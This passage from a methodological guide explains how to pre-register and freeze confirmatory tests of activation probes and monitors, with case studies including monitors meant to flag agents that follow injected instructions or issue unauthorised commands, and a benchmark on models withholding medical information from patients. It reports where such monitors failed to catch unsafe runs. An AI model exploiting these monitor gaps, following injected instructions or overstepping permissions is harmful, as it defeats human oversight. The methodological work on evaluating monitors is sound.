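The table compares the two for different numbers of candidate probes. It assumes that one candidate has a true gain of 0.03, the others have true gains of 0.01, and the estimated gains of all candidates vary independently. The researcher tests only the candidate with the largest gain on the exploratory data.

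| Candidates | Best probe chosen, 100/250 | Best probe chosen, 175/175 | Gain confirmed, 100/250 | Gain confirmed, 175/175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 65% |
| 3 | 69% | 78% | 60% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 53% | 41% | 40% |
| 160 | 8% | 15% | 21% | 20% |

The uneven split is clearly better when there are few candidates, and the two splits are about equal when there are many. Cutting the list of candidates helps far more than changing the split. The chance of confirming a gain is below 50% under either split with ten candidates, but 80% under the uneven split with a single candidate chosen on other grounds.

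The table does not account for the benefit of more training data. A probe trained on 175 positives may be better than one trained on 100, but its true gain would have to be about 0.036 instead of 0.030 to make up for the smaller test set. A learning curve on early exploratory data can show whether that increase is plausible.

In a test of an agent facing prompt injection, Gao used 345 cases to fit the monitors, 119 to calibrate them and 119 to test them. The small test set contained 38 positives, two short of the minimum of 40. Moving seven cases from fitting to testing would have given 126 test cases, which at the same rate would have contained 40 positives on average.

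### What cross-validation can replace

Cross-validation would use all 350 positives for both training and testing. The power would be about 91% if the results were independent, but they are not, and Zeng and colleagues found that the usual tests then give too many false positives.

Nested cross-validation prevents one kind of leak, in which the data used for scoring also influence the choice of settings. *Have I Seen Enough?* holds out a fifth of the videos in each of five outer rounds. It chooses the probe's settings using three inner rounds on the remaining videos, and only then scores the held-out fifth with the probe.

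Cross-validation works for choices that a program makes inside each round. But if the researcher has already looked at all 350 positives and decided to read the last token or drop an awkward kind of run, that decision depends on data from every fold, and running cross-validation afterwards can't undo that.

Kim and colleagues faced this problem because they had inspected their 2,000 test examples while developing their methods. They then fixed the methods and ran five-fold cross-validation on the 7,000 training examples. The AUROCs ranged from 0.514 to 0.529, similar to the 0.500 to 0.543 on the test examples. They acknowledge that an unseen benchmark would give stronger evidence. Their main conclusion is still fairly safe, because tuning methods on a test set normally raises the scores and these stayed near chance. The same reasoning would not support a claimed gain of 0.03, because tuning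 on the test set could have produced it.

If a team has only 60 positives in total, grouped cross-validation is usually the best use of them, but the result is exploratory.

### Freezing the analysis

1. **Fix everything that can change the result.** This includes the code, the weights of every predictor, the preprocessing, the exclusions, the thresholds and the random seeds. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of when a model that writes database queries should abstain, fixed its seeds, split schemes and decision rules before generating the data for its main comparison. It labels most of its later analyses post hoc.
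2. **Rehearse.** The researcher runs the complete scoring script on exploratory data, including a few runs with missing values or tied scores. Errors found here cost nothing.
3. **Hash the files.** A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the string, so anyone can check later that the script and weights are the ones the researcher froze. It can't show that nobody looked at the data first.
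4. **Store labels and activations separately.** One program records the activations without access to the outcomes, and only the scoring script combines them. In a study of how models represent the options they reject, Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, sealed the activations apart from the answers and logged every access. Sion notes that an administrator could still have bypassed this seal.
5. **Count the positives.** A support gate is a minimum number of cases, set in advance, below which the study gives no verdict. The researcher checks it using the labels alone, before any scores exist.
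6. **Score once.** The script records that the evaluation has started, calculates the planned results and stops. A failure before the script produces any results is harmless. Sion's first attempt to record activations stopped on a wrong file path before the model had processed anything, so Sion corrected the path and ran it again.
7. **Keep failed runs in the record.** In the prompt-injection test, Gao planned 1,190 attempts and 25 did not finish. Gao did not replace them. If agents crash more often after attempting something forbidden, replacing the crashed runs removes positives from the sample.

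For the running example, the gate could be 200 positives, which still gives 71% power. The gate prevents the researcher from presenting an uninformative failure as a negative result, and from announcing a gain that is probably exaggerated. The significance test keeps its 5% false-positive rate with or without it. The gate should also require a minimum number of scenarios, since 200 positives from two scenarios would support very little.

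### How repeated use of a test set leaks information

A researcher can overfit to a test set without training on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They simulated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

They split the cases evenly between a training set and a holdout. Their simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then classified cases by a vote of the 500 kept features with the strongest training correlations. This classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout. Each check had revealed only a little about the holdout, but the classifier combined the results of 500.

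Dwork and colleagues proposed placing a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts from a limited budget. In the same simulation, this prevented overfitting to the holdout.

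The method helps little in the running example. Dwork and colleagues had 10,000 holdout cases, and their program could still report an accuracy up to 0.04 from the holdout value, which is more than the target gain. Even those settings were too loose for their mathematical guarantee to apply. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter version that returns only yes or no.

Collecting a fresh test set for each decision also works, but it is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives sample sizes for measuring the losses of T models to within ε, all with probability 1 − δ:

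models fixed in advance: ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

fresh data for each model: T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten models, ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, these come to about 3,300 and 33,000 cases.

In practice, reuse has done less damage than these results suggest it could. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that accuracy generally fell on the new images, but models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, with little or no sign of overfitting through reuse. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a similar result from a study of about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. The evidence is more mixed for automatic tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the validation data in about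 60% of tuning runs and some in the other 40%.

These results are reassuring about large benchmarks. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 examples, and most of the evidence is about ranking models that often differ by a lot. But an earlier section showed that with only 250 positives, searching through useless probes can produce a gain as large as 0.03.

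### After an accidental look

Accidental looks at the confirmation split usually happen during routine work, such as when a script prints results for every split or a colleague plots the whole dataset. The researcher should first write down what was visible, who saw it and when.

If the researcher froze and hashed the whole analysis before anyone looked at the confirmation split, the test can go ahead unchanged, because what they saw can't affect it. The report should still mention that someone looked. If someone opened only a few scenarios, the researcher can remove those scenarios, as long as their scores play no part in the choice.

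If the analysis was still open to change, the split is no longer a confirmation split. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends demoting an old test set to validation data. In the running example, the researcher would gain 250 positives for training and exploration but need another 12,500 runs for a new test.

A counting argument from Dwork and colleagues sometimes provides a less demanding solution. If what the researcher saw was one of only m possible results, it could have led to at most m different analyses. Testing the chosen analysis at a level of 5%/m keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

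If the researcher learned only whether an earlier version passed or failed, m is 2, and the power with 250 positives falls from 80% to 72%. If they saw the gain to three decimal places, somewhere between −0.05 and 0.10, m is 151 and the power falls to 22%. The argument also requires that they saw nothing else, such as the scores of individual runs. Once someone has seen the numbers, collecting new data is usually the only good option.

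### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao tested whether activation monitors that rank cases well also work as alarms, comparing a monitor that used only visible information with one that also used activations. Gao froze the protocol before collecting test data for two of the four settings, but audited the other two retrospectively, after seeing earlier results on the same benchmarks.

| Setting | Event to predict | Protocol frozen in advance | AUROC, visible information → combined | Positives caught at the 5% setting |
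|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A request is high-stakes | No | 0.940 → 0.957 | 38% → 64% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | No | 0.899 → 0.935 | 61% → 72% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will carry out an injected instruction | Yes | 0.786 → 0.799 | 2 of 38 → 1 of 38 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | A browser agent will fail its task | Yes | 0.850 → 0.871 | No usable threshold |

At the 5% setting, Gao chose each threshold so that false alarms should affect no more than 5% of negative cases.

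Activations raised the share of positives caught in both retrospective settings, by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points on LASR (8 to 14). Removing duplicated requests from LASR reduced its gain to 8 points (5 to 12). With a looser limit of 10%, the gain was 4 points on LASR (1 to 7) and 8 points on Models Under Pressure, where the interval included zero.

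These gains depend partly on the comparator. The comparator for Models Under Pressure used only the words of the request, while LASR's also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Neither combined monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both settings.

AgentDojo was a harder test. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as positive if the agent carried out the injected instruction at least once. In cross-validation on the fitting data, the combined monitor had already scored 0.014 below the comparator. Gao still ran the frozen test, without switching to a layer or method that looked better.

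A secondary monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. For each case, the threshold had to allow for the highest-scoring safe attempt out of up to ten. Many unsafe attempts scored higher than a typical safe attempt, but none scored higher than the highest-scoring safe ones. At the 10% setting, the monitor caught four cases.

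The test had 38 positives, two short of its minimum, but Gao did not add any. The monitor caught none of the 38, which puts the 95% upper limit for its detection rate at about 9%, and two more cases would barely change that limit. The minimum would have mattered more if the monitor had done well, because Gao could not have used the result to claim a working alarm.

ST-WebAgentBench, the browser-agent test from an earlier section, had only 23 calibration negatives, too few for any threshold, and its gain in AUROC was not distinguishable from zero. Its test data had 28 independent negatives, one fewer than the plan required.

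Gao also tried a new method on LASR after seeing the test results, training a monitor to rank well at low false-alarm rates. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% setting from 78% to 81%. A researcher who had stopped there would have recommended the method, but when Gao then froze a version for the 5% setting, detection there fell from 72% to 57%.

Neither frozen setting confirmed a gain from activations. The retrospective gains could still be real, because the settings differed in their tasks and comparators and both frozen tests were small.

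### "Before the Choice"

Sion had enough cases to pass the support gate. It is a clear example of a sealed test, although it did not study a rare event. Each "world" was a small map, described in text, with two starting actions that led along separate branches to rewards. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model chose an action, and a probe read its activations just before the answer. Sion tested whether the probe could identify a state on the branch that the model was about to reject.

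Sion generated 300 families of worlds for development and another 300 for the locked test. Each family had 16 variants, so each set contained 4,800 worlds, and no family appeared in both. Sion used 226 of the development families to train the probes and the other 74 to help choose among them. A probe succeeded only if it picked the right state from six candidates in both worlds of a related pair, which happens by chance about 2.8% of the time.

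The best probe succeeded on only 3.0% of development pairs, while a simple predictor using text features and the model's choice succeeded on 15.6%. Sion still froze the probe and the comparators and opened the locked data once. After ties and 1,000 worlds where the model had chosen the worse action were excluded, 293 primary pairs from 200 families remained, above the required minimum of 180 pairs and 100 families.

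The hypothesis had four parts. The probe had to beat four comparators, each with a 95% interval entirely above zero.

| Comparator | Its success rate | Probe's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompt's word representations | 0.0% | 2.0 points (0.7 to 3.8) |
| Probes trained on scrambled answers | 2.0% | 0.0 points (−2.1 to 2.0) |
| Text features and the model's choice | 19.5% | −17.4 points (−22.0 to −12.9) |
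| Elimination based on other states | about 2.0% | 0.1 points (−1.6 to 2.0) |

The probe succeeded on 2.0% of pairs and passed only the first of the four comparisons, so the hypothesis failed. Even a good probe would pass all four only 41% of the time if each comparison had 80% power and their errors were independent. But this probe was far behind the text features, so a larger sample would not have helped.

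Sion treated the locked data as used up and returned to the development data to find out why the probe had failed. The probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. The locked test had therefore shown that this probe did not work, but gave little evidence about what the activations contained. Testing the probe before the freeze on something known to be present would have revealed the problem without using up the locked data.

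Sion then redesigned the worlds and the probe, and required the new probe to identify a state on the chosen branch at least 80% of the time. It reached 88.6%. On the rejected branch, its accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.18). Sion estimated that a new locked test with 600 families would have only about 35% power to detect an effect of that size, and decided not to run it.

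## Writing the registration and reporting departures from it

The running example now has a target gain, a sample size, a layer, a position and a set of frozen files. The registration records these decisions in one dated document.

### A complete registration for the running example

The public registry AsPredicted uses a short form, which van Miltenburg and colleagues reproduce. Researchers use it to state whether any data exist yet, what their hypothesis is, how they will measure the outcome, which analyses will test the hypothesis, which cases they will exclude and how many cases there will be. The table covers similar questions for the running example, in which the researcher has explored 5,000 runs containing 100 positives and will collect the runs for the final test after filing the plan.

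| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding the probe's score to the text comparator improves the ranking of runs by their risk of an unauthorised action. |
| Outcome | A run is positive if the agent issues a command that its operator's permissions forbid, even if the command fails. A command that ambiguous instructions could permit does not count. A program applies the rule, and two people who see neither score check every flagged run. |
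| Data | New runs, from scenarios that do not appear in the exploratory data. Collection stops at 250 checked positives, after the current batch, or at 16,000 runs. |
| Slice | All runs. The script compares each positive only with negatives from its own setting, attacked or ordinary. |
| Layer | 23 of 32, chosen from a published study of similar models. |
| Position | The last token before each command. Each run keeps its highest score. Commands after the first unauthorised one do not count. |
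| Comparator | A text classifier trained on the same runs as the probe. It reads all the text up to the same token, including the agent's written reasoning. |
| Metric | Incremental AUROC. Average precision and recall at a 1% false-positive rate are secondary. |
| Target effect | 0.03, or about 12 more detections per 10,000 runs at the 5% threshold. |
| Test | The 95% interval from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of whole scenarios must lie above zero. If it does, the same test follows for attacked runs alone. |
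| Minimum positives | 200, from at least 100 scenarios. |
| Exclusions | Runs that crash before the first command. The report gives their number. |
| Already seen | All 5,000 exploratory runs, with an estimated gain of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.017. No confirmation run exists yet. |

Writing the entries down exposes gaps. The researcher had decided to keep each run's highest score, but had not said whether to count commands after the unauthorised action. If they are counted, the probe could score well by recognising an action that had already happened. If they are excluded, positive runs contain fewer commands and have fewer chances of a high score. This affects both predictors, but the comparator's AUROC may fall below 0.80, so the researcher should check it on exploratory runs before filing.

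The limit of 16,000 runs also follows from another entry, since it lets the study reach its minimum of 200 positives if the prevalence is at least 1.25%. If those 200 came from the minimum of 100 scenarios, two from each, an intraclass correlation of 0.3 would lower the power from 71% to about 60%.

The last part of the registration specifies the conclusion to be drawn from every possible result. With 250 positives, the standard error should be about 0.011, and the decision rules from the earlier section divide the possible estimates into four ranges.

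| Estimated gain | Registered conclusion | Chance if the true gain is 0 | Chance if the true gain is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.012 | Any gain is too small to be useful | 88% | 5% |
| 0.012 to 0.021 | The study did not settle the question | 10% | 15% |
| 0.021 to 0.048 | The probe improves the ranking, by an amount that may or may not reach 0.03 | 2.5% | 75% |
| Above 0.048 | The probe improves the ranking by more than 0.03 | Under 0.1% | 5% |

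The conclusion depends on the intervals, so these cutoffs will change with the actual standard error. If the standard error is below about 0.008, the whole interval can lie between zero and 0.03, in which case the researcher concludes that the probe adds something but too little to be useful. With fewer than 200 positives, the researcher publishes the counts and the interval and draws no conclusion.

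Researchers can't complete some entries until the predictors exist. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a two-part form. Before training any model, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the inputs, the data split, the metric and the baselines. After training but before testing, the researcher records the final method, its settings and random seeds, whether anyone has accessed the test data, and any changes to the earlier answers. In the running example, the outcome, the metric and the target belong in the first part, and the hashes of the trained predictors in the second.

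Even before the first part, Hofman and colleagues let researchers look at missing values and the range of each variable, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. When they tried the form on volunteers, they enforced this by shuffling the outcome columns in the practice data, which kept every distribution intact but destroyed the correlations. A team can shuffle its own data in the same way so that colleagues can write and debug analysis code without learning anything about the gain.

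### What each kind of registration proves about timing

| Form | Who vouches for the date | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The registry | The plan existed on that date | Whether the researcher had already seen the data |
| Registered report | The journal and its reviewers | The plan existed, and reviewers had accepted it, before the journal saw any results | The same, though reviewers may demand changes that a finished study could not make |
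| Private dated commit | The researcher | Very little to outsiders | Whether the date is genuine |

Hofman and colleagues suggest committing both parts of the form to the project's code repository, which means saving a dated version of them in a version-control program such as git, as a lightweight alternative to a registry. But git takes the date from the author's computer, and the author can set it by hand or rewrite the history later. Pushing the commit to a public repository straight away makes the date more convincing, because other people may then have copies that would contradict a rewritten history.

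Researchers can register a plan without making it public right away. When van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote in 2021, the Open Science Framework (OSF) allowed researchers to keep a registration private for up to four years, and AsPredicted allowed it indefinitely. Privacy protects ideas, but it also lets someone file 20 versions of a plan and later reveal only the one that worked, with a genuine time stamp. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing prevents researchers from filing several registrations or "preregistering" a study they have already run.

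The running example has an advantage here because the researcher generates the data. If the registry's date precedes the first confirmation run in the computing logs, the researcher can't have seen the outcomes when writing the plan. Those logs should come from a system the researcher doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's billing records.

### The case for registering predictive studies

Hofman and colleagues argue that a held-out test set isn't enough of a safeguard for prediction studies, because researchers can choose an easy version of the problem before they reach the test set. Their example comes from earlier work on predicting how widely people will share a social-media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be nearly 100% accurate, mostly because very few posts do, while one that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of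 the variation. A researcher who tries both during training and reports only the first can follow every rule about test data and still mislead readers.

Hofman and colleagues studied how six PhD students who worked on machine learning used the form in 90-minute sessions. Each student had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers and could choose among 12 outcome variables. Several had trouble committing to a plan. One wanted to register both a classification and a regression, and another considered registering two ways of filling in missing values. A third registered a plan to replace missing values with the mean, came to prefer the most common value during training, but kept the mean because of the plan.

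The interviewers then asked what the students would do if the test result was worse than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as changing the model's size or settings. Five of the six, including two of those three, saw some value in registration, and all six saw at least one obstacle, such as the time it takes.

These sessions show that filling in the form makes people confront choices they would otherwise leave open. Whether it also makes published results more accurate is unknown, because there was no comparison group and nobody measured the bias in the students' estimates. The split over reusing test data also suggests that a form is a poor substitute for restricting access to the data.

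Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue more broadly for pre-registration in language research, where they found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. In their experience it adds little work, since researchers have to write most of the same text for an ethics board or the eventual paper. They note that most language studies use existing public datasets, but think registration is still worthwhile if the model's outputs and scores don't exist yet and the researchers say how well they know the data.

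A journal accepts a registered report before seeing the study's results, so it can't favour positive ones. An ordinary registration gives no such guarantee, and the researcher can still leave a failed study unpublished, although a public entry shows that the study was planned.

### Objections and replies

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, answer van Miltenburg and colleagues with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one in favour of registration and one sceptical. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers assess every plan, so the dialogue's complaints about reviewers' time and bureaucracy apply more to registered reports than to a form on a public registry.

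The sceptic points out that researchers can explore their data first and register afterwards. In his hypothetical example, Hippocrates examines ten soldiers with brain injuries, sees which of his two hypotheses fits, and registers only that one. The other speaker replies that researchers should register before collecting data. The sceptic responds that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few NLP papers introduce a new dataset. This is a serious problem for work on shared benchmarks, but less so for agent studies, where researchers can pay to generate new runs.

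He also worries that registration will push people towards safe hypotheses. If reviewers trust registered studies more, supervisors will steer students towards predictions that are likely to succeed, and the share of positive results could even rise. This incentive remains even though exploratory work needs no registration. Researchers can reduce it by publishing exploratory results labelled as exploratory, and journals can help by accepting them.

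A single study can give a negative answer to a narrow question, such as the question in the running example of whether one frozen probe adds 0.03 to one frozen comparator in a defined set of scenarios. The sceptic's next objection is about broader claims. One setting in which a technique helps is enough to show that it works, the sceptic says, but showing that it doesn't work would require testing every implementation, model and dataset. That difficulty comes from the breadth of the claim, and both speakers agree that registration can't reduce it.

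Public plans may also encourage teams to register ideas they never study, which could discourage others from pursuing them. A laboratory with more computers could also read a team's plan and finish first. Keeping the registration private until publication solves both problems, but two teams may then unknowingly do the same study. Van Miltenburg and colleagues would welcome this, since independent studies with similar results make a finding more reliable.

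Finally, the sceptic worries that people who have publicly predicted a result will work harder to defend it. He adds that a negative first result creates extra paperwork, because the researcher has to register new experiments to establish it. A plan that already states what to conclude from a negative result, as in the table above, avoids most of that work.

Søgaard and colleagues propose a compromise that would require registration only for confirmatory research on applications where society can tolerate little risk, such as medical or legal decision support, and would let authors relabel a study as exploratory. They argue that in most language research, a false positive wastes some computing time and other researchers soon correct it. A monitor for unauthorised actions is a high-risk application, because a company that believes the monitor works may give its agents more access. Søgaard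 and colleagues also note that there is little evidence on whether registration increases trust in science, and the only study they cite on the question was underpowered.

### A sealed test with a clear negative result

*Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (Chachamovits, 2026) reports a confirmatory test that failed and a second study that departed from its plan. Both concern Chachamovits's earlier theory that angles, or phases, calculated from a language model's activations might show whether its internal state stays consistent as it processes text. Many language models use similar angles to represent word order, rotating pairs of numbers by an amount that depends on a token's position.

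The first study tested whether such features help predict when a model will follow the wrong source. Each prompt contained an official register that gave a project's status, such as VOID, and zero, two, four or six copies of an unverified note that gave a different status. A case was positive if the model answered with a status other than the register's.

To calculate the main phase features, called PC-2, Chachamovits found the directions in which activations varied most in the training prompts and paired them into planes. The features measured how closely, within those planes, the activations at 18 positions before the model's answer lined up with those at an earlier reference position. The baseline was strong because it already combined facts about the prompt, the model's uncertainty, an ordinary probe and other geometric measurements of the activations. Chachamovits therefore tested whether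 phase features add to other activation signals, which is harder than adding to text.

Chachamovits froze the trained predictors and then scored the sealed cases. The features would advance to further work only if they met three conditions:

- the 99% interval for the gain in AUROC excluded zero
- the gain was at least 0.05
- a second, smaller model showed a gain in the same direction.

| | Main model | Second model |
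|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,136 | 1,063 |
| Positives | 175 | 346 |
| Baseline AUROC | 0.7993 | 0.8811 |
| AUROC with phase features | 0.8002 | 0.8813 |
| Gain | +0.00087 | +0.00019 |

The 99% interval for the main model ran from −0.0046 to +0.0069, so the features failed both conditions there. They met the third condition, but that means little because a useless feature has about an even chance of moving the second model's AUROC in the same direction as the first's.

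The interval is very narrow for a study with 175 positives. Chachamovits gives no standard error, but a 99% interval is about 5.15 standard errors wide, so the standard error is roughly 0.0022. At the 99% level, 80% power requires a true gain of about 3.4 standard errors, or roughly 0.008. These figures are approximate because the interval came from a bootstrap that resampled groups of four related prompts and may not be symmetric.

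With a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUROC estimates, the formula from the earlier section gives a standard error of about 0.013, six times the observed one. The observed standard error implies a correlation of about 0.994. The phase features barely changed the ranking, so the two AUROCs rose and fell together in almost every resample and their difference hardly varied.

A feature that raised the AUROC by 0.05 would have to move many positives past many negatives, so the two rankings would differ more and the interval would widen. At a standard error of 0.013, the smallest gain the study could reliably detect is about 0.045, not 0.008. The second condition required the estimate to reach 0.05, so the true gain would have to be about 0.06 for the study to pass it 80% of the time.

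The negative result is still sound, because the interval describes the scores that these features produced. It rules out a gain of 0.05 or even 0.01 for this model, task and way of building the features. But the correlation from a failed feature is unreliable for planning. If the researcher in the running example put 0.994 into the sample-size formula, the formula would give eight positives as enough to detect a gain of 0.03.

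### A selection rule that changed

In a second study, Chachamovits used the same collection of prompts to test whether answers to matched prompts changed as the number of repetitions rose. A case counted as positive if the answer changed, which happened in 221 of 1,415 comparisons. Chachamovits tried 15 versions of the features, 13 from single layers and two that combined layers.

The data came in seven blocks, numbered b0 to b6. Under a protocol signed on 11 August, Chachamovits would develop the features on b0 to b4, choose one version on b5 and evaluate it once on b6. On 9 September, Chachamovits instead applied a new rule to the development blocks, b0 to b4. A version advanced if it beat the baseline on average over the repeated splits, beat it in at least four of the five blocks, and had a positive average difference across the blocks.

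No version passed. Only layer 25 had a positive average gain (0.00027), and it beat the baseline in three blocks. The other 14 versions did worse than the baseline.

Chachamovits searched the protocol, notebooks and project notes and recovered no amendment that authorised the new rule. According to the notebook that applied it, earlier results had already shown differences of only thousandths. An earlier publication described the rule as already applied, and the new report corrects this. Records from August contain the same selection statistics, along with flags marking the step as complete, but Chachamovits doesn't confirm any run of the notebook before 9 September. The available notebook also can't be identified as the source of those records, because it would have filled in some values that they leave empty. Hashes don't show when the records were made.

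The study still supports the claim that none of the 15 versions showed a useful gain on the development data. Chachamovits recalculated the statistics from saved predictions, and they matched the August records. The new rule was also not especially strict, because a useless feature, equally likely to help or hurt in each block, would win at least four of five blocks about 19% of the time.

Chachamovits can't claim that the features failed a sealed test, or that the rule was in place before the results. The development blocks were also used to tune the models, and every block was used for both training and testing. b5 and b6 can't provide an untouched test either, because the first study had already used them in its sealed set. Chachamovits therefore calls the result a "retrospective development selection" and argues against promoting layer 25 or relaxing the rule.

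### Labelling the status of each analysis

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, uses labels to make such distinctions visible throughout a long project. The work tests whether language models calculate intermediate results that they never write down, such as a + b on the way to a + b − c. An appendix lists dozens of analyses, each with its status and outcome, and defines four labels:

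| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pre-registered | A commit fixed the thresholds and possible verdicts before the run |
| Rule before running | The analysis was post hoc, but Shalev Merin wrote down how to read the result before seeing it |
| Exploratory | The code contained a decision rule before the data existed, but no frozen registration did |
| Pilot | The run helped to design a later registration and had no decision rule |

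The table also contains less flattering entries, such as "post hoc, no rule" and a rule written after the estimates were known. Recording whether and when a rule was written is more informative than dividing the work into planned and unplanned, because readers can give more weight to an unplanned analysis if its rule was written in advance.

The label "pre-registered" can mislead on its own. In one pre-registered study, the measured effect was 0.118 against a bar of 0.15, and the verdict was "unclear". Shalev Merin then pre-registered a second study with a bar of 0.025. Word problems passed the new bar but would have failed the old one. Both studies deserve the label, but readers can tell that the bar changed only from the accompanying note, "bar set after Study 1". In another case, the frozen code required 90% accuracy where the registration specified 50%. Shalev Merin corrected the code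 after the first run and recorded the correction in the status column.

The project also shows how to replace a method that fails. A test for whether a value follows the arithmetic operation missed a value that the model was certainly computing. Shalev Merin studied the failure, designed a new test, froze it, and judged it only on cases not used in the design. One of those cases was unusable because the model's accuracy was 78%, below the required 80%. Merin added a replacement case after the other results were known and disclosed this in the table.

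### Comparing the registered analysis with the actual one

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presents the registered and actual analyses side by side for several claims. The benchmark uses 60 scenarios to test whether language models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. Gringras registered eight hypotheses on OSF before collecting the main data. An appendix describes the departures from the registration, and the main text repeats the important ones next to the results they affect.

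| Registered | Done | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot data in the main analyses | 540 of 785 scores came from a pilot | A second judge, scoring other responses, found a smaller gap between patients and doctors (0.22 instead of 0.38) |
| Test by scenario, without empty responses | Main test included empty responses | All six models passed the main test, but only five passed the registered one |
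| No system prompt | A short generic system prompt | Not measured |

The second row shows why running both versions is worthwhile. With the registered analysis, the result for GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.08 and did not pass, but a reader who saw only the main test would have believed that the finding held for every model. The first row is harder to assess because the judges differed in more than the responses they scored. One was a Claude model that also graded its own answers, and most of the second judge's gap came from a single other model.

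Gringras also reports registered predictions that failed. One was that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors. The rank correlation was 0.10, but with five models it would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. An equivalence test also failed to show that the correlation was close to zero, so the data support neither a correlation nor the absence of one.

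The registration set two standards for the scenarios in which caution was the right response: the average omission score should be at most 1, and the upper end of its interval should be at most 1.5. The average was 1.15, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.37, so the result missed the first standard but met the second. Gringras reports both outcomes, but registering a single standard for each claim would have avoided the ambiguity.

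Gringras did not keep the detailed records for 245 of the scores, so readers cannot recalculate some of the results from the released data. A registration should therefore list the files the researcher will keep as well as the analyses they will run.

A stricter policy would treat any claim as descriptive once its analysis departs from the plan. The researcher could still report the estimate and its interval, but not say that the hypothesis passed. This removes arguments about whether a particular change was harmless. But if the rule covered every correction, a study's claims would become descriptive even if someone had only fixed a wrong file path before any results existed. For the running example, it is reasonable to apply the rule only to departures that the researcher chose after seeing scores, or that could have depended on them.

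Suppose the money runs out after 236 positives. After scoring, the researcher also discovers that 12 of those runs were harmless, because the operator had granted permission in a file that the labelling program did not read. The report could include this table:

| Planned | Done | When decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 250 positives or 16,000 runs | Stopped at 236 positives | Before scoring | Power falls from 80% to 78% |
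| Use the program's labels after two people check them | Relabelled 12 runs as negative | After scoring | Gain falls from 0.024 to 0.019, and the interval now includes zero |

Stopping early leaves the main claim intact, because the decision did not depend on the scores. Relabelling makes the claim descriptive, because the result that passed used wrong labels and the researcher ran the corrected analysis after seeing the scores. The report should include both estimates. The same policy would apply if relabelling had raised the gain, though a researcher would be most tempted to ignore the policy then.

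### Counting passes and failures

A study with many predictions can report them as a scorecard. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied calculations in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but makes no other error. They located the layers that write the sign, then tested whether subtracting a "minus" direction from the activations there would change the sign.

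One research team used 1,000 cases to choose layers and set standards, and kept 2,253 new cases for testing. Before scoring any of the new cases, they committed six predictions per model to git, with a numerical pass mark, exclusions and a denominator for each. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed and six failed.

That count isn't a success rate for the theory, because even if all 29 predictions were true, only about 23 would pass if each test had 80% power. Some passes are also stronger evidence than others. Three of the predictions that passed were that interventions would have almost no effect on one model, Phi-4. A weak intervention would also pass those tests, so the result is convincing mainly because the same method changed up to 93% of wrongly written minus signs in another model, compared with about 4% in the new cases for Phi-4.

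Agarwal and colleagues attribute the Gemma model's near-misses to the layers at which they had agreed to score it. For the Qwen model's single miss, they report that the expected pattern appears one layer later. Both explanations may be right, but they came after the results, and checking one layer later gives the prediction a second chance to succeed. The scorecard is useful because it still counts the failures, however they are explained.
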